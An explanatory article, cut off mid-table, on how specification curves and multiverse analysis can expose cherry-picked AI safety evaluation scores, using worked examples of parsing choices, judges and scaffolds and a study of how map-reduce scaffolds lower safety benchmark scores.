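# Specification curves and Bayesian model averaging for AI evaluation results: can they stop cherry-picked safety claims?

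## Why one evaluation score stands for many possible results

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks used to measure what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of correct answers or the share of harmful requests refused. That number depends on a dozen or more decisions about how to pose the questions, run the system and mark the responses, and other reasonable decisions would have produced a different number. A developer can therefore try many combinations, publish the one that suits its claim and leave the rest unreported. Statisticians call this selective reporting, more commonly known as cherry-picking.

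Two statistical methods from outside AI are relevant to this problem. A specification curve charts the results of every reasonable combination of choices, sorted by size. Bayesian model averaging combines estimates from several statistical models of the same data, giving more weight to the models that the data support better. How well either method can counter a cherry-picked safety claim depends on what the choices are and which of them change the data.

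### From a test question to a percentage

An evaluation might include this school arithmetic question: "A baker sells 14 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does the baker sell in all?" The answer is 42. This question is one item among hundreds, and the tester first chooses which items to include.

The next choice is the prompt, the text that presents the item to the model. The tester can send the bare question, add eight solved examples before it ("eight-shot" prompting), or tell the model to write out its reasoning before answering ("chain-of-thought" prompting). The tester then chooses the scaffold, software around the model that gives it tools, splits its task or has its answers reviewed. The baker's question hardly needs a scaffold, but a test of whether a model can break into a computer network does.

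A score can also depend on the model's settings, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and the token limit, which caps the length of the response. The company that hosts the model can affect the score too. *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that different hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that responses vary somewhat even at temperature zero.

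Suppose the model ends its response with "so the baker sells forty-two loaves". A scoring program that looks for digits at the end finds none, and the tester must decide how to treat this parse failure. If 900 of 1,000 responses are right, 60 are wrong and 40 are unreadable, the score is 90 percent when unreadable responses count as wrong and about 94 percent when the tester drops them. When an item has no fixed answer, such as one testing whether the model flatters the user or corrects them, a second model usually does the marking. The score then also depends on which model the tester chooses as judge and what marking instructions it receives.

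Finally, the tester chooses how to summarize the results. They may average over all items, count an item as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, or report the score for the worst category instead of the mean.

These decisions fall into two groups. Elicitation choices (items, prompt, scaffold, temperature, token limit) change what the system is asked or how it runs. Analysis choices (the parsing rule, the judge, the treatment of parse failures, the summary statistic) change how the tester scores, filters or models existing responses. A tester can rescore saved responses with a different judge a year later, but trying a different prompt means running the system again. The new responses may also reflect a different fact about the system.

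The network's guidance makes nearly the same distinction, between generating outputs and evaluating them. It recommends always scoring every model in a comparison the same way, but it allows prompts and settings to differ, because a prompt that works badly on one model reveals little about what that model could do with a better prompt.

Five prompts, three scaffolds and two temperatures make 30 configurations, each a complete set of elicitation choices. Two judges and two ways of treating parse failures turn those 30 configurations into 120 specifications, each a complete path from system to result. Running the 30 configurations takes substantial computing time, but scoring their outputs in four ways adds little, which makes it easy to search for a better number.

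### Three institutes and one model

In autumn 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same benchmarks on Meta's Llama-3.1 405B to find out how well their methods agreed. One benchmark was GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. All three teams used eight-shot prompting with chain-of-thought, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Their results still differed by more than 5 percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024).

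The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in output parsing and the token limit. Singapore's figure then rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, compared with 96.4 percent for the United States and 94.8 percent for the United Kingdom. Parsing is an analysis choice, so improving it can recover an answer that is already in the log, but if the token limit, an elicitation choice, cut the model off before it reached the answer, only a new run will help.

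The second benchmark, a reading test called SQuAD2.0 that includes unanswerable questions, is a harder case because the teams varied the prompts on purpose, so there was no bug to fix. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples and got 73.3 on the benchmark's accuracy measure. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The American team used chain-of-thought, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. The British and American teams reported error margins of 0.4 and 0.3 points, although their scores were more than 9 points apart. Each score is a fair measurement of the model under one configuration, but a reader who saw only one score and its small margin would not have known how much the result changed under the others.

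The institutes were cooperating and had no stake in the score. They also chose easy, widely used benchmarks, so the exercise provides evidence about procedure but little about the safety of any system. It prompted at least one larger study, on how scaffolds change safety scores, which is described in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026). That study had its own near miss. A fault in the answer-extraction code created a 48-point gap on one benchmark, and the scores looked normal enough to pass. Official standards are still young. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance in January 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

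### Two ways to look safe

A safety claim is a statement that a system is acceptably safe in some respect, supported partly by evaluation results. Examples include "The model refuses 98 percent of requests for help with weapons" and "The model cannot plan a cyberattack without expert help." These claims matter because developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes.

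A developer has an incentive to report high scores on tests of good behaviour, such as honesty or the refusal of harmful requests, and low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking. Its handling of unreadable responses can help with either, since dropping them raises an honesty score and counting them as failures lowers a hacking score.

A low score is also easier to get than a high one. A developer has to search for a configuration that works to raise a score, but can keep a score low by not searching very hard. The International Network's guidance warns that without effective elicitation, an evaluation can underestimate abilities that a model does not display under default settings. A model that refuses to attempt a hacking task fails it, so the tester also has to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards switched on. A developer that runs one plain configuration and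 publishes the result has not chosen among several results, but the score may still be far too low.

All of this can happen in good faith, because engineers are more likely to look for a bug after a disappointing score than after a welcome one.

### What the number is meant to estimate

Some disputes about a score are disputes about the estimand, the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates can be almost identical but differ in uncertainty, because generalized accuracy has to allow for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. A difference between two models can therefore be reliable on the benchmark but not across the wider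 population of questions.

Testers usually express that uncertainty as a confidence interval. If the sampling were repeated many times, 95 percent of the 95 percent confidence intervals would contain the true value. A system that gets 400 of 500 questions right scores 80 percent, with an interval from about 76.5 to 83.5 if the questions are a random sample. The interval accounts for the sampling of questions under one configuration but not for other prompts the tester might have used, which is why the SQuAD2.0 exercise could have such small margins and such large gaps.

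Many safety results are comparisons, which involve more analysis choices. An analyst estimating the effect of a scaffold may add a covariate to the statistical model, meaning a variable other than the one under study, such as each question's topic or length. The analyst must also choose a scale for the effect. Suppose a system gives a safe answer to 90 of 100 questions when tested directly and to 80 of 100 inside a scaffold. The risk difference is one proportion minus the other, here 80% − 90% = −10 percentage points. The odds ratio is one odds divided by the other, where odds are the number of safe answers divided by the number of unsafe ones. The odds are 80/20 = 4 with the scaffold and 90/10 = 9 without it, so the odds ratio is 4/9, or about 0.44.

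The proportion of safe answers fell by 11 percent, a ratio of 0.89, but a hasty reader will take the odds ratio of 0.44 to mean that it fell by more than half. Cochrane, which sets methods for reviews of medical trials, calls this misreading "quite common" and notes that it exaggerates effects, most of all when the event is frequent. The size of the change also depends on which event the analyst counts, because unsafe answers doubled, from 10 to 20. Both figures are true of the same 200 responses, and the developer chooses which one to report.

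### The best of twenty

Selection can also manufacture a good score out of nothing. Suppose a developer tests 20 configurations, every one of which has a true score of 80, and each measurement carries an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. (A test of about 180 questions has an error of roughly that size.) The largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution has an expected value of about 1.87. On average, then, the best configuration will read

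80 + 1.87 × 3 ≈ 85.6,

and the worst will read about 74.4. A developer that wants a high score reports the first and a developer that wants a low score reports the second, though all 20 configurations are equally good.

A confidence interval gives little protection when only the best of many runs is reported. For a single run reported whatever its result, the chance that the whole 95 percent interval lies above the true score is 2.5 percent. For the best of 20 independent runs, it is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent.

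Real searches differ from this illustration in at least two ways. The first is that configurations usually face the same questions, which makes the inflation smaller. A lucky draw of easy questions raises all their scores together, so the best one stands out less. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the expected best score falls to about 84.0; at 0.9 it falls to 81.8. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate this effect for developers that privately test several versions of a model and submit the best. Across the scenarios they try, 27 correlated versions need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the strength of the correlation. But outsiders can see neither the number of versions nor the correlation. Even with full data, the estimated correlation depends on how it is calculated. For one family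 of five related models, Yang and Chen got 0.90 when they pooled all questions, 0.46 for the overall score that a leaderboard would rank, and 0.92 for that score when they resampled whole subjects in one of the benchmarks instead of single questions.

The second departure is that configurations can differ in their true scores as well as by luck, as they did in the SQuAD2.0 results. If the true scores also vary around 80 with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the errors stay independent, the best of 20 scores is now about 87.9, and on average half of its excess over 80 is real. Testing on more questions would shrink the half that comes from luck. The other half would remain, because that configuration really does score higher, and reporting only its score would still mislead readers about the system in general.

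Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck alone inflates the top scores on public leaderboards. They repeatedly redrew the tasks of 14 benchmarks and ranked the entries again each time. They estimated that the top score overstates the ability of the entry holding it by about 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks with 173 entries, the correction lowered the leaders' score from 79.2 to 78.3 percent. Of the 13 new records set on that benchmark in 2025, 7 beat the previous record by less than this correction. These estimates cover only selection among published entries, so any private search before submission would add to the inflation.

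*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few developers could privately test many variants on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the responses of two anonymous models, and withdraw the scores they did not like. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They recommend making every submitted result permanently public, including those from private variants.

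Selection can also happen when no score is withheld. A tester who repeatedly adjusts the prompt while watching the result on the final test items has in effect tried many configurations and kept the best, even if only the last run appears in a table. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ranks this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It advises testers to tune on one part of the items, typically 70 to 80 percent, report results only on items not used for tuning, and record every setting they tried and discarded.

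## How a specification curve is built, read and tested

Holding out some test items protects a score against over-tuned prompts, but the tester still has to choose which configuration and scoring rules to report. A specification curve removes that choice by reporting the results for all the combinations under consideration.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson proposed the method in behavioural research, in *Specification Curve* (2015), as a partial remedy for selective reporting. The analyst lists the reasonable specifications, estimates and charts them, and tests whether the results as a whole are compatible with no effect. The published version, *Specification Curve Analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020), keeps these steps but replaces one of the test statistics. In both versions, every specification reanalyses the same fixed data, so only the analysis choices vary.

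### Choosing the specifications

Their main example is a 2014 study which reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously and prepare less. The researchers had to decide which storms to include, how to measure the femininity of a name, which covariates to add, what type of regression to run and what form the prediction should take. They left out the two deadliest storms, Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416), and had people rate each name's femininity on an 11-point scale. Keeping one or both storms, or sorting the names into male and female, would have been just as reasonable. Combining the options for all five decisions gave Simonsohn and colleagues 1,728 specifications.

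A specification belongs on the list if it is theoretically justified (it tests the hypothesis), statistically valid for the data, and not redundant. For example, taking the logarithm of x + 1 and of x + 1.1 are both valid ways to reduce a variable's skew, but they are practically the same analysis, so only one is included. The analyst then combines the options in every possible way and deletes combinations that make no sense. If too many remain to compute, a random sample of a few thousand is enough.

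No algorithm can draw up this list, and two experts will draw up different ones. Simonsohn and colleagues accept this and use it to distinguish two kinds of dispute. If researchers agree on which analyses are valid but have reported different ones, their curves will look much the same. If they disagree about what is valid, they need better theory, because more analysis of the same data won't resolve the disagreement. The dispute over the hurricane study seemed to be about validity. Critics published four letters in the same journal, each defending a specification in which the effect vanished. One specification had an extra term involving storm damage, and another left damage out altogether. The curve made it unnecessary to decide who was right, because even with the original set of storms and the original treatment of damage, changing almost any other choice made the effect statistically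 non-significant.

The list can of course be rigged, though it is harder to rig a whole family of analyses unnoticed than to pick one.

### Reading the chart

The chart has two panels. The upper one plots the estimates from lowest to highest, often with confidence intervals or a colour for the significant ones. The lower one has a row for every option, with a mark under each estimate that used it. An option makes little difference if its marks spread evenly along the row, but raises or lowers the estimates if they bunch at one end.

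In the hurricane example, the estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 pointed in the predicted direction, but only 37 were significant at the 5 percent level. Because 1,728 columns would not fit on a page, the chart shows the 50 lowest estimates, the 50 highest and a random 200 from between. The lower panel shows that a negative estimate required an unusual combination of choices, such as leaving out the year of the storm and taking the logarithm of the damage. A smoothed version of the chart by Simonsohn and colleagues shows that about half of the specifications with the lowest estimates left out the year, compared with about a fifth of those near the median.

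Multiverse analysis, the wider practice of running all reasonable specifications and reporting the spread, developed alongside this method. The statistician Andrew Gelman and three co-authors introduced it under that name in 2016, and he looks back on it in Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman's *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*. The 2016 team reanalysed a study which claimed that women's religiosity and politics shift with their fertility over the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. They varied five decisions about how to prepare the data, such as which days count as fertile and whether a woman who is "dating" counts as single, then ran the same analysis on each of the 120 resulting versions of the first data set. For religiosity, the original study had reported a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect)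 of 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 versions gave a significant result.

That analysis varied the data preparation and left the statistical model mostly alone. It displayed p-values in histograms and did not test them jointly. A specification curve usually varies the model as well, plots effect sizes and adds a joint test. The distinction has since faded. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide by 18 researchers from several disciplines, uses "multiverse analysis" as the umbrella term and counts the specification curve as one form of it.

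### Why a count of significant results is no test

Of the 1,728 hurricane estimates, 1,704 have the same sign, but the joint test gives a p-value of 0.156, so agreement this strong would not be unusual even if the names had no effect. The specifications all analyse nearly the same storms, so if a few deadly storms happen to have feminine names, almost every estimate will reflect that.

Counts of significant results have the same defect. Suppose there is no effect and an analyst runs 12 tests at the 5 percent level. If the tests are independent, the chance that three or more are significant is about 2 percent. If they are copies of one another, the chance is 5 percent, because either all 12 are significant or none are. Real specifications fall between these two cases, and no simple formula gives the probability for them.

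Simonsohn and colleagues handle this by simulation. They shuffle the names among the hurricanes and leave the rest of the data unchanged, so any link between names and deaths is accidental. They then run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and record the resulting curve. Repeating this 500 times shows what curves look like when names have no effect, while accounting for the overlap between specifications. The real data gave 37 significant estimates. At least that many appeared in 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets, so the p-value is 425/500, or 0.85.

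The test needs a single number to summarize each curve. The 2020 version offers three, which Semken and Rossell (2022), in *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*, list as follows:

- the median of all the estimates;
- the share of specifications with a significant effect in the predicted direction;
- the average Z value, where Z is roughly an estimate divided by its standard error.

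The median doesn't account for how precise each estimate is. It also gives a specification that omits a necessary covariate the same weight as one that includes it, so omitted-variable bias can affect the result. The share of significant results depends on a strict cutoff, so a p-value of 0.051 counts the same as a much larger one. The average Z value doesn't depend on a cutoff, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in practice.

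These statistics can disagree. The 2015 paper, which used the share of estimates with the majority sign instead of the average Z value, also reanalysed an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. The finding that applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer calls back held up well, with a median gap of 3.1 percentage points and a p-value below 0.002. The experiment also found that these applicants gained less from a better résumé. For that finding, the p-value was 0.030 using the median, 0.13 using the share of estimates with the majority sign and 0.162 using the share of significant results. An analyst who sees all three results before choosing a statistic can therefore cherry-pick the one that suits their claim.

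Shuffling keeps the comparison fair even when an individual regression rests on a false assumption and therefore produces too many false positives, because it will produce too many in the shuffled data as well. Simonsohn and colleagues checked this with simulated counts that broke the assumptions of a Poisson regression, a standard model for count data. Single regressions found a non-existent effect more than 40 percent of the time, while the joint test's false positive rate stayed at or just above the intended 5 percent.

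The procedure assumes exchangeability, which means that if the names had no effect, any hurricane could equally well have had any other's name. This assumption is easiest to defend when someone assigned the treatment at random. For other data, the method uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing observations.

### Twelve specifications of one AI evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to replace scaffold A, which sends each request to the model once, with scaffold B, which splits it into steps. A critic suspects that B makes the system less safe. The developer runs both scaffolds on the same 200 harmful requests with two prompts, one plain and one detailed, and collects 800 responses. A program extracts the final answer from each response, and either of two judges can mark that answer as safe or unsafe. If the program can't extract an answer, the developer can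 count this parse failure as unsafe, drop it, or count it as safe because an unreadable answer gives an attacker nothing to use. Two prompts, two judges and three treatments of parse failures make 12 specifications. Each one estimates the safe rate under B minus the safe rate under A.

With the plain prompt and judge 1, scaffold A produces 172 safe answers, 24 unsafe ones and 4 unreadable ones. Scaffold B produces 154, 26 and 20. If unreadable answers count as unsafe, the safe rates are 77 percent for B and 86 percent for A, a difference of −9.0 points. Dropping them gives 154/180 − 172/196, or −2.2 points. Counting them as safe gives 87 − 88 = −1.0 point. The other nine estimates (all figures are invented) come from the same kind of arithmetic, and together they form this curve:

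| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, B − A (points) | −9.0 | −7.5 | −6.0 | −4.0 | −3.5 | −3.0 | −2.2 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.5 |
| Plain prompt | ● | ● | | | | | ● | | ● | | ● | ● |
| Detailed prompt | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | | ● | | ● | | |
| Judge 1 | ● | | ● | | ● | ● | ● | | ● | | | |
| Judge 2 | | ● | | ● | | | | ● | | ● | ● | ● |
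| Unreadable counts as unsafe | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | | | | | |
| Unreadable dropped | | | | | ● | | ● | ● | | | ● | |
| Unreadable counts as safe | | | | | | ● | | | ● | ● | | ● |

The developer could report only the last column and say that B is slightly safer, while the critic could report only the first and say that B is much worse. The full table shows that the treatment of unreadable answers matters most, since the four lowest estimates all come from counting them as unsafe. The choice of judge has a smaller but consistent effect. With everything else equal, the estimate is always lower with judge 1 than with judge 2, by 1.4 to 2.0 points. Sorting by size makes that pattern hard to see, so comparing matched pairs is useful as well as looking at the rows.

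The median estimate is −2.6 points. To find out whether chance alone could produce it, the analyst shuffles the scaffold labels within each item:

1. Toss a coin for each of the 200 requests. On heads, swap the labels A and B on the responses to that request, under both prompts. On tails, leave them alone. Each response keeps its prompt, its parse status and both judges' verdicts.
2. Recompute all 12 estimates from the relabelled responses, applying the three treatments of parse failures afresh, and record the median.
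3. Repeat this, say, 9,999 times.
4. Count how many shuffled medians are −2.6 or lower, add one for the real data, and divide by 10,000.

If 812 shuffled medians are that low, the one-sided p-value is 813/10,000, or about 0.08. The same shuffles also work for the other two statistics. The analyst only moves labels, so there is no need to run the system again or pay for more judging.

Labels must be swapped within a request, because requests differ in how easily they draw an unsafe answer. Moving labels between requests would lose the advantage of testing both scaffolds on the same ones. Each request's coin toss must apply to all 12 specifications, because separate tosses would break the overlap between specifications that the test is meant to preserve. Requests that are rewordings of one another should also share a toss.

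The overlap makes a large difference to the answer. Suppose the average Z value in this example is −1.2. If the 12 estimates were independent, that average would have a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.29, when there is no effect, and −1.2 would be more than four standard deviations from zero. If they have an average correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is

√((1 + 11 × 0.5)/12) ≈ 0.74,

and −1.2 is only about 1.6 standard deviations from zero. The first calculation makes the case against B look conclusive, and the second leaves it open.

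A small p-value here would not necessarily mean that the scaffold changed how harmful the responses were. The shuffle assumes that, without an effect, A and B would produce the same mix of responses to each request, including unreadable ones. If scaffold B garbled its output more often but was no more harmful, the test could still reject the null hypothesis. If the developer ran A in March and B in April, and the hosting company changed something in between, the test could not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the scaffold.

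### What a flat or a ragged curve proves

Rohrer and colleagues distinguish three uses for a multiverse and trust some more than others. The first is reflection and critique, in which an analyst takes a published study, asks what else the researchers might plausibly have done, and sees how much would have changed. The 2016 fertility analysis is one example, and another is an outside auditor's curve that shows how easily a developer could have got a better number.

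The second use is persuasion, which works only if the results are fairly uniform and readers accept the list of specifications. Rohrer used a specification curve in 2017 to argue that birth order has little effect on personality traits such as risk-taking. For almost every trait, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski ran specification curves on three data sets about teenagers and concluded that digital technology use has at most a small association with well-being. Twenge and colleagues disputed some of the choices, ran their own curve on the same data, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being.

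The third and more ambitious use is inference, where the analyst does not know the answer and hopes to get it from the curve. *The Many Worlds of Analysis*, the opening chapter of a book on the method, supports this use on the grounds that multiverse analysis shows how far results depend on the evidence and how far on researchers' choices. Rohrer and colleagues are much more doubtful. They object mainly that the specifications often have no common estimand. If two analyses answer different questions, we have no reason to expect the same answer from both, and the spread between their results is a poor measure of how uncertain either one is.

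Including unjustified models in a multiverse can exaggerate how much results depend on the choice of model. In political science, Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that results in their field vary greatly with that choice. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg reanalysed their work. According to Rohrer and colleagues, many of the models were no longer justified once she had specified a clear estimand, and those models had produced much of the variation. Her research group, Quantitative Social Research, argues in *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025) for "a few thoughtful models" over billions of regressions.

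The invented evaluation has the same flaw on a small scale. Counting unreadable answers as unsafe measures how often the system gives a safe, readable answer. Counting them as safe measures how often it avoids giving a harmful one. Dropping them measures how safe the readable answers are. A company choosing a customer-service bot may care about the first measure, and someone worried about weapons instructions will care more about the second, but the overall median of −2.6 points measures neither.

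Readers are also likely to mistake a frequent result for a probable one. Rohrer and colleagues call this the "illusion of probability", a phrase borrowed from research on data visualization. Eleven of the 12 estimates are negative, but this does not make it 92 percent likely that B is less safe. An analyst could add three near-copies of the harshest specification and raise the share to 14 out of 15 without learning anything.

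### Separate curves for separate questions

Short and colleagues defend the method by building much of this criticism into it. They ask whether each specification is defensible, meaning that it could pass peer review as the only analysis in a paper. They also ask whether it is equivalent to the others, meaning that swapping it for another would not change what is being measured, which effect is being estimated, or how precisely. Many analyses are defensible but not equivalent. In a memory test, for example, psychologists may report the proportion of correct answers or a sensitivity index that corrects for a tendency to say yes. Both are common, but the first measures overall accuracy and the second measures the ability to tell old items from new.

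The guide takes its criterion of equivalence from the psychologists Del Giudice and Gangestad, who sort decisions into three types. If the options are equivalent, they belong on the same curve. If one option is clearly better, the analyst drops the inferior one. If nobody can tell, the analyst has to decide whether to include the doubtful option in an exploratory analysis. Where specifications have different estimands, Short and colleagues suggest running a separate multiverse for each estimand. They allow exceptions. For example, someone who wants to know why a body of research fails to replicate should include whatever its researchers actually do, even if the estimands differ.

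For the two scaffolds, this gives three curves of four estimates each. When unreadable answers count as unsafe, the estimates run from −9.0 to −4.0, with a median of about −6.8. When the analyst drops them, the median is −1.8 and every estimate is still negative. When they count as safe, the median is −1.0 and the estimates fall on both sides of zero. These curves are much more useful than a single curve with a median of −2.6, because they show that scaffold B probably makes the system worse at giving usable safe answers, with little sign that it makes the system give more harmful ones. But each curve needs its own joint test, and running three tests makes a false positive more likely, so the developer should say in advance which question the safety claim concerns.

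In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) did something similar with real data. They reanalysed a study that used a language model to detect personality traits in statements by German politicians, varying the classifier, the prompt, the sample and the statistical model to produce 960 combinations. Two of their statistical models had different estimands, so they drew two curves. The original finding mostly kept its direction in both. They also marked how often each classifier failed to give a usable answer, which a chart of estimates alone would not have shown. One language model failed more than 50 percent of the time, and its failures were spread unevenly across the political parties being compared, so dropping or ignoring them would have risked biasing the comparison.

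Short and colleagues agree that analysts should never treat specifications as independent samples. They also point to newer methods that do more than the joint test, which can reject the hypothesis that there is no effect anywhere on the curve but cannot identify which specifications show one. A procedure published by Girardi and colleagues in 2024 can identify them while limiting the risk of even one false positive across the whole set.

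The reply is convincing when someone can spell out how two questions differ, as with the parse failures, but weaker when it is unclear whether they are equivalent. For example, judge 1 may be a little stricter than judge 2 about the same behaviour, or it may count vague hints as unsafe where judge 2 counts only working instructions. The two judges belong on one curve only in the first case, and the analyst cannot tell from the scores alone which case applies. Short and colleagues report that researchers still disagree over whether two procedures that treat the data differently can ever count as equivalent. Rohrer and colleagues worry, more cynically, that without a preregistered plan researchers may call two analyses equivalent when it suits their result. The guide therefore recommends that analysts register the list of specifications before they see any results, with a reason for each option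 they include or leave out.

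## Specification curves of AI safety evaluations

In 2026 a researcher at Harvard and a team at Microsoft each drew specification curves for AI safety evaluations. The Harvard study tested whether a model becomes less safe inside a scaffold, and the Microsoft study examined how much a measured rate of deception depends on the tester's method. In both, reasonable choices of method moved the score by far more than its margin of error. Several prominent numbers in the Harvard study also changed when the author corrected the data.

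### How a scaffold can lose the answer options

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put 2,617 questions to six models of early 2026: Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The paper first appeared in March. A revision in October removed faulty records and changed several results, so its figures supersede the earlier ones. The questions come from four benchmarks:

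- BBQ has 800 questions about social bias. A typical one describes two people and asks which of them was bad with money. In half the questions the passage doesn't say, and the right answer is "unknown". In the other half it does say.
- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat a popular misconception.
- The sycophancy test has 500 opinion questions in which the user's own views are plain from the start. The safe answer is the one that doesn't simply go along with them.
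- XSTest and OR-Bench, which the study treats as one benchmark of 500 requests, test whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound alarming.

The first three benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a program can extract the chosen letter and compare it with a key. Gemini 3 Flash judged the responses to the fourth.

Each model answered these questions in four configurations. The direct configuration sends the question once. ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", lets the model think in steps and call simple tools such as a calculator for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent configuration, a second copy of the model checks the first copy's answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false statements, and the first copy may then revise it once. In map-reduce, a common pattern for large jobs, the model splits the task into sub-questions, separate calls to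 the model ("workers") answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

Map-reduce is poorly suited to multiple-choice questions because each worker receives only its own sub-question. If a question with four options is about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, one worker might be asked what people believe about knuckle cracking and another what causes arthritis, and neither would receive the options. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found option markers such as "(A)" in the original question in 75 of them. The markers appeared in none of the 150 prompts to the first worker, 3 of the 148 to the second and 5 of the 125 to the third. The final call receives the whole question again, but also several answers that the workers wrote without the options.

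To find out how much this matters, Gringras ran a variant that adds the options to every worker's prompt. Five of the models answered the same 200 questions, half from BBQ and half from TruthfulQA, and gave this many safe answers:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
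| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

With map-reduce, the five models gave 173 fewer safe answers in total, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, about 60 percent. Opus recovered nearly all of its lost answers, and Llama recovered none. The comparison is imperfect because the variant also told the workers to consider the options and was a separate run. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the drop. On another set of 200 questions, a prompt that only asked for step-by-step reasoning changed the scores of five models by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points.

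### An average of opposite effects

Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9 percent of direct responses were safe, compared with 75.1 percent under ReAct, 75.0 percent under the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6 percent under map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe responses by 7.3 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one additional unsafe response for every 14 questions. The odds ratio is 0.64, although the proportion of safe responses fell by only about a tenth.

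The other two scaffolds each lowered the average by 0.8 points. Both effects are statistically significant because the sample is so large, but they are small enough to pass an equivalence test. Before collecting the data, Gringras registered a margin of 2 points in either direction. A scaffold counts as practically equivalent to direct use if the 90 percent confidence interval for its effect lies entirely inside that margin. Passing this test is better support for a safety claim than finding no significant difference, because a study can miss a real difference if its sample is too small.

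Even so, the equivalence holds only for the average. Of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark, 4 pass the same test on their own. ReAct's small average effect includes a fall of about 5 points on XSTest and OR-Bench, and the effects of the other two scaffolds, in percentage points, differ even more between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Safe when asked directly | Change under multi-agent | Change under map-reduce |
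|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +2.1 | +0.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −0.5 | +8.4 |

Most of the drop in scores under map-reduce comes from TruthfulQA, the benchmark that Gringras had expected scaffolds to leave unchanged. Based on these figures, the average effect on the other three benchmarks is roughly −1.5 points. With a different mix of questions, map-reduce might have looked nearly harmless or much worse.

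The effect of map-reduce varies as much across models as across benchmarks. It lowered Opus's overall score by 15.5 points and DeepSeek's by 15.1, but slightly raised Llama's and Gemini's. The six-model average is therefore of little use to a company that deploys only one model.

Sycophancy is the most extreme case. With map-reduce, the share of answers in which the model resisted the user's view fell 16.8 points for Opus, from 49.0 to 32.2 percent, and rose 18.8 points for Llama, from 11.0 to 29.8 percent. The other three models with usable data changed by −4.2, +1.2 and +3.3 points, so the average across the five hardly moved.

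One possible reason is how each model splits the question into sub-questions. Final answers were sycophantic 74.6 percent of the time when the sub-questions mentioned the user's political leaning, values or opinions, and 60.3 percent of the time when they did not. Opus put such details into its sub-questions for about half of the items and Llama for about a quarter. But Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and the questions that lead models to include such details may produce more sycophantic answers however they are split.

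A much smaller experiment found a similar dependence on the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) tested three models under four scaffolds and collected 180 transcripts, which outside coders scored without knowing the scaffold. A scaffold that told the model to help users check its answers raised one model's score to the top of the scale and made no measurable difference to another's. With only about 15 transcripts for each pairing of model and scaffold, the experiment can detect a contrast that large but few smaller ones.

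Gringras also compared answer formats directly by giving five models 220 items as both multiple-choice and open questions. Every call included the full question, and the models produced 4,400 responses.

| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
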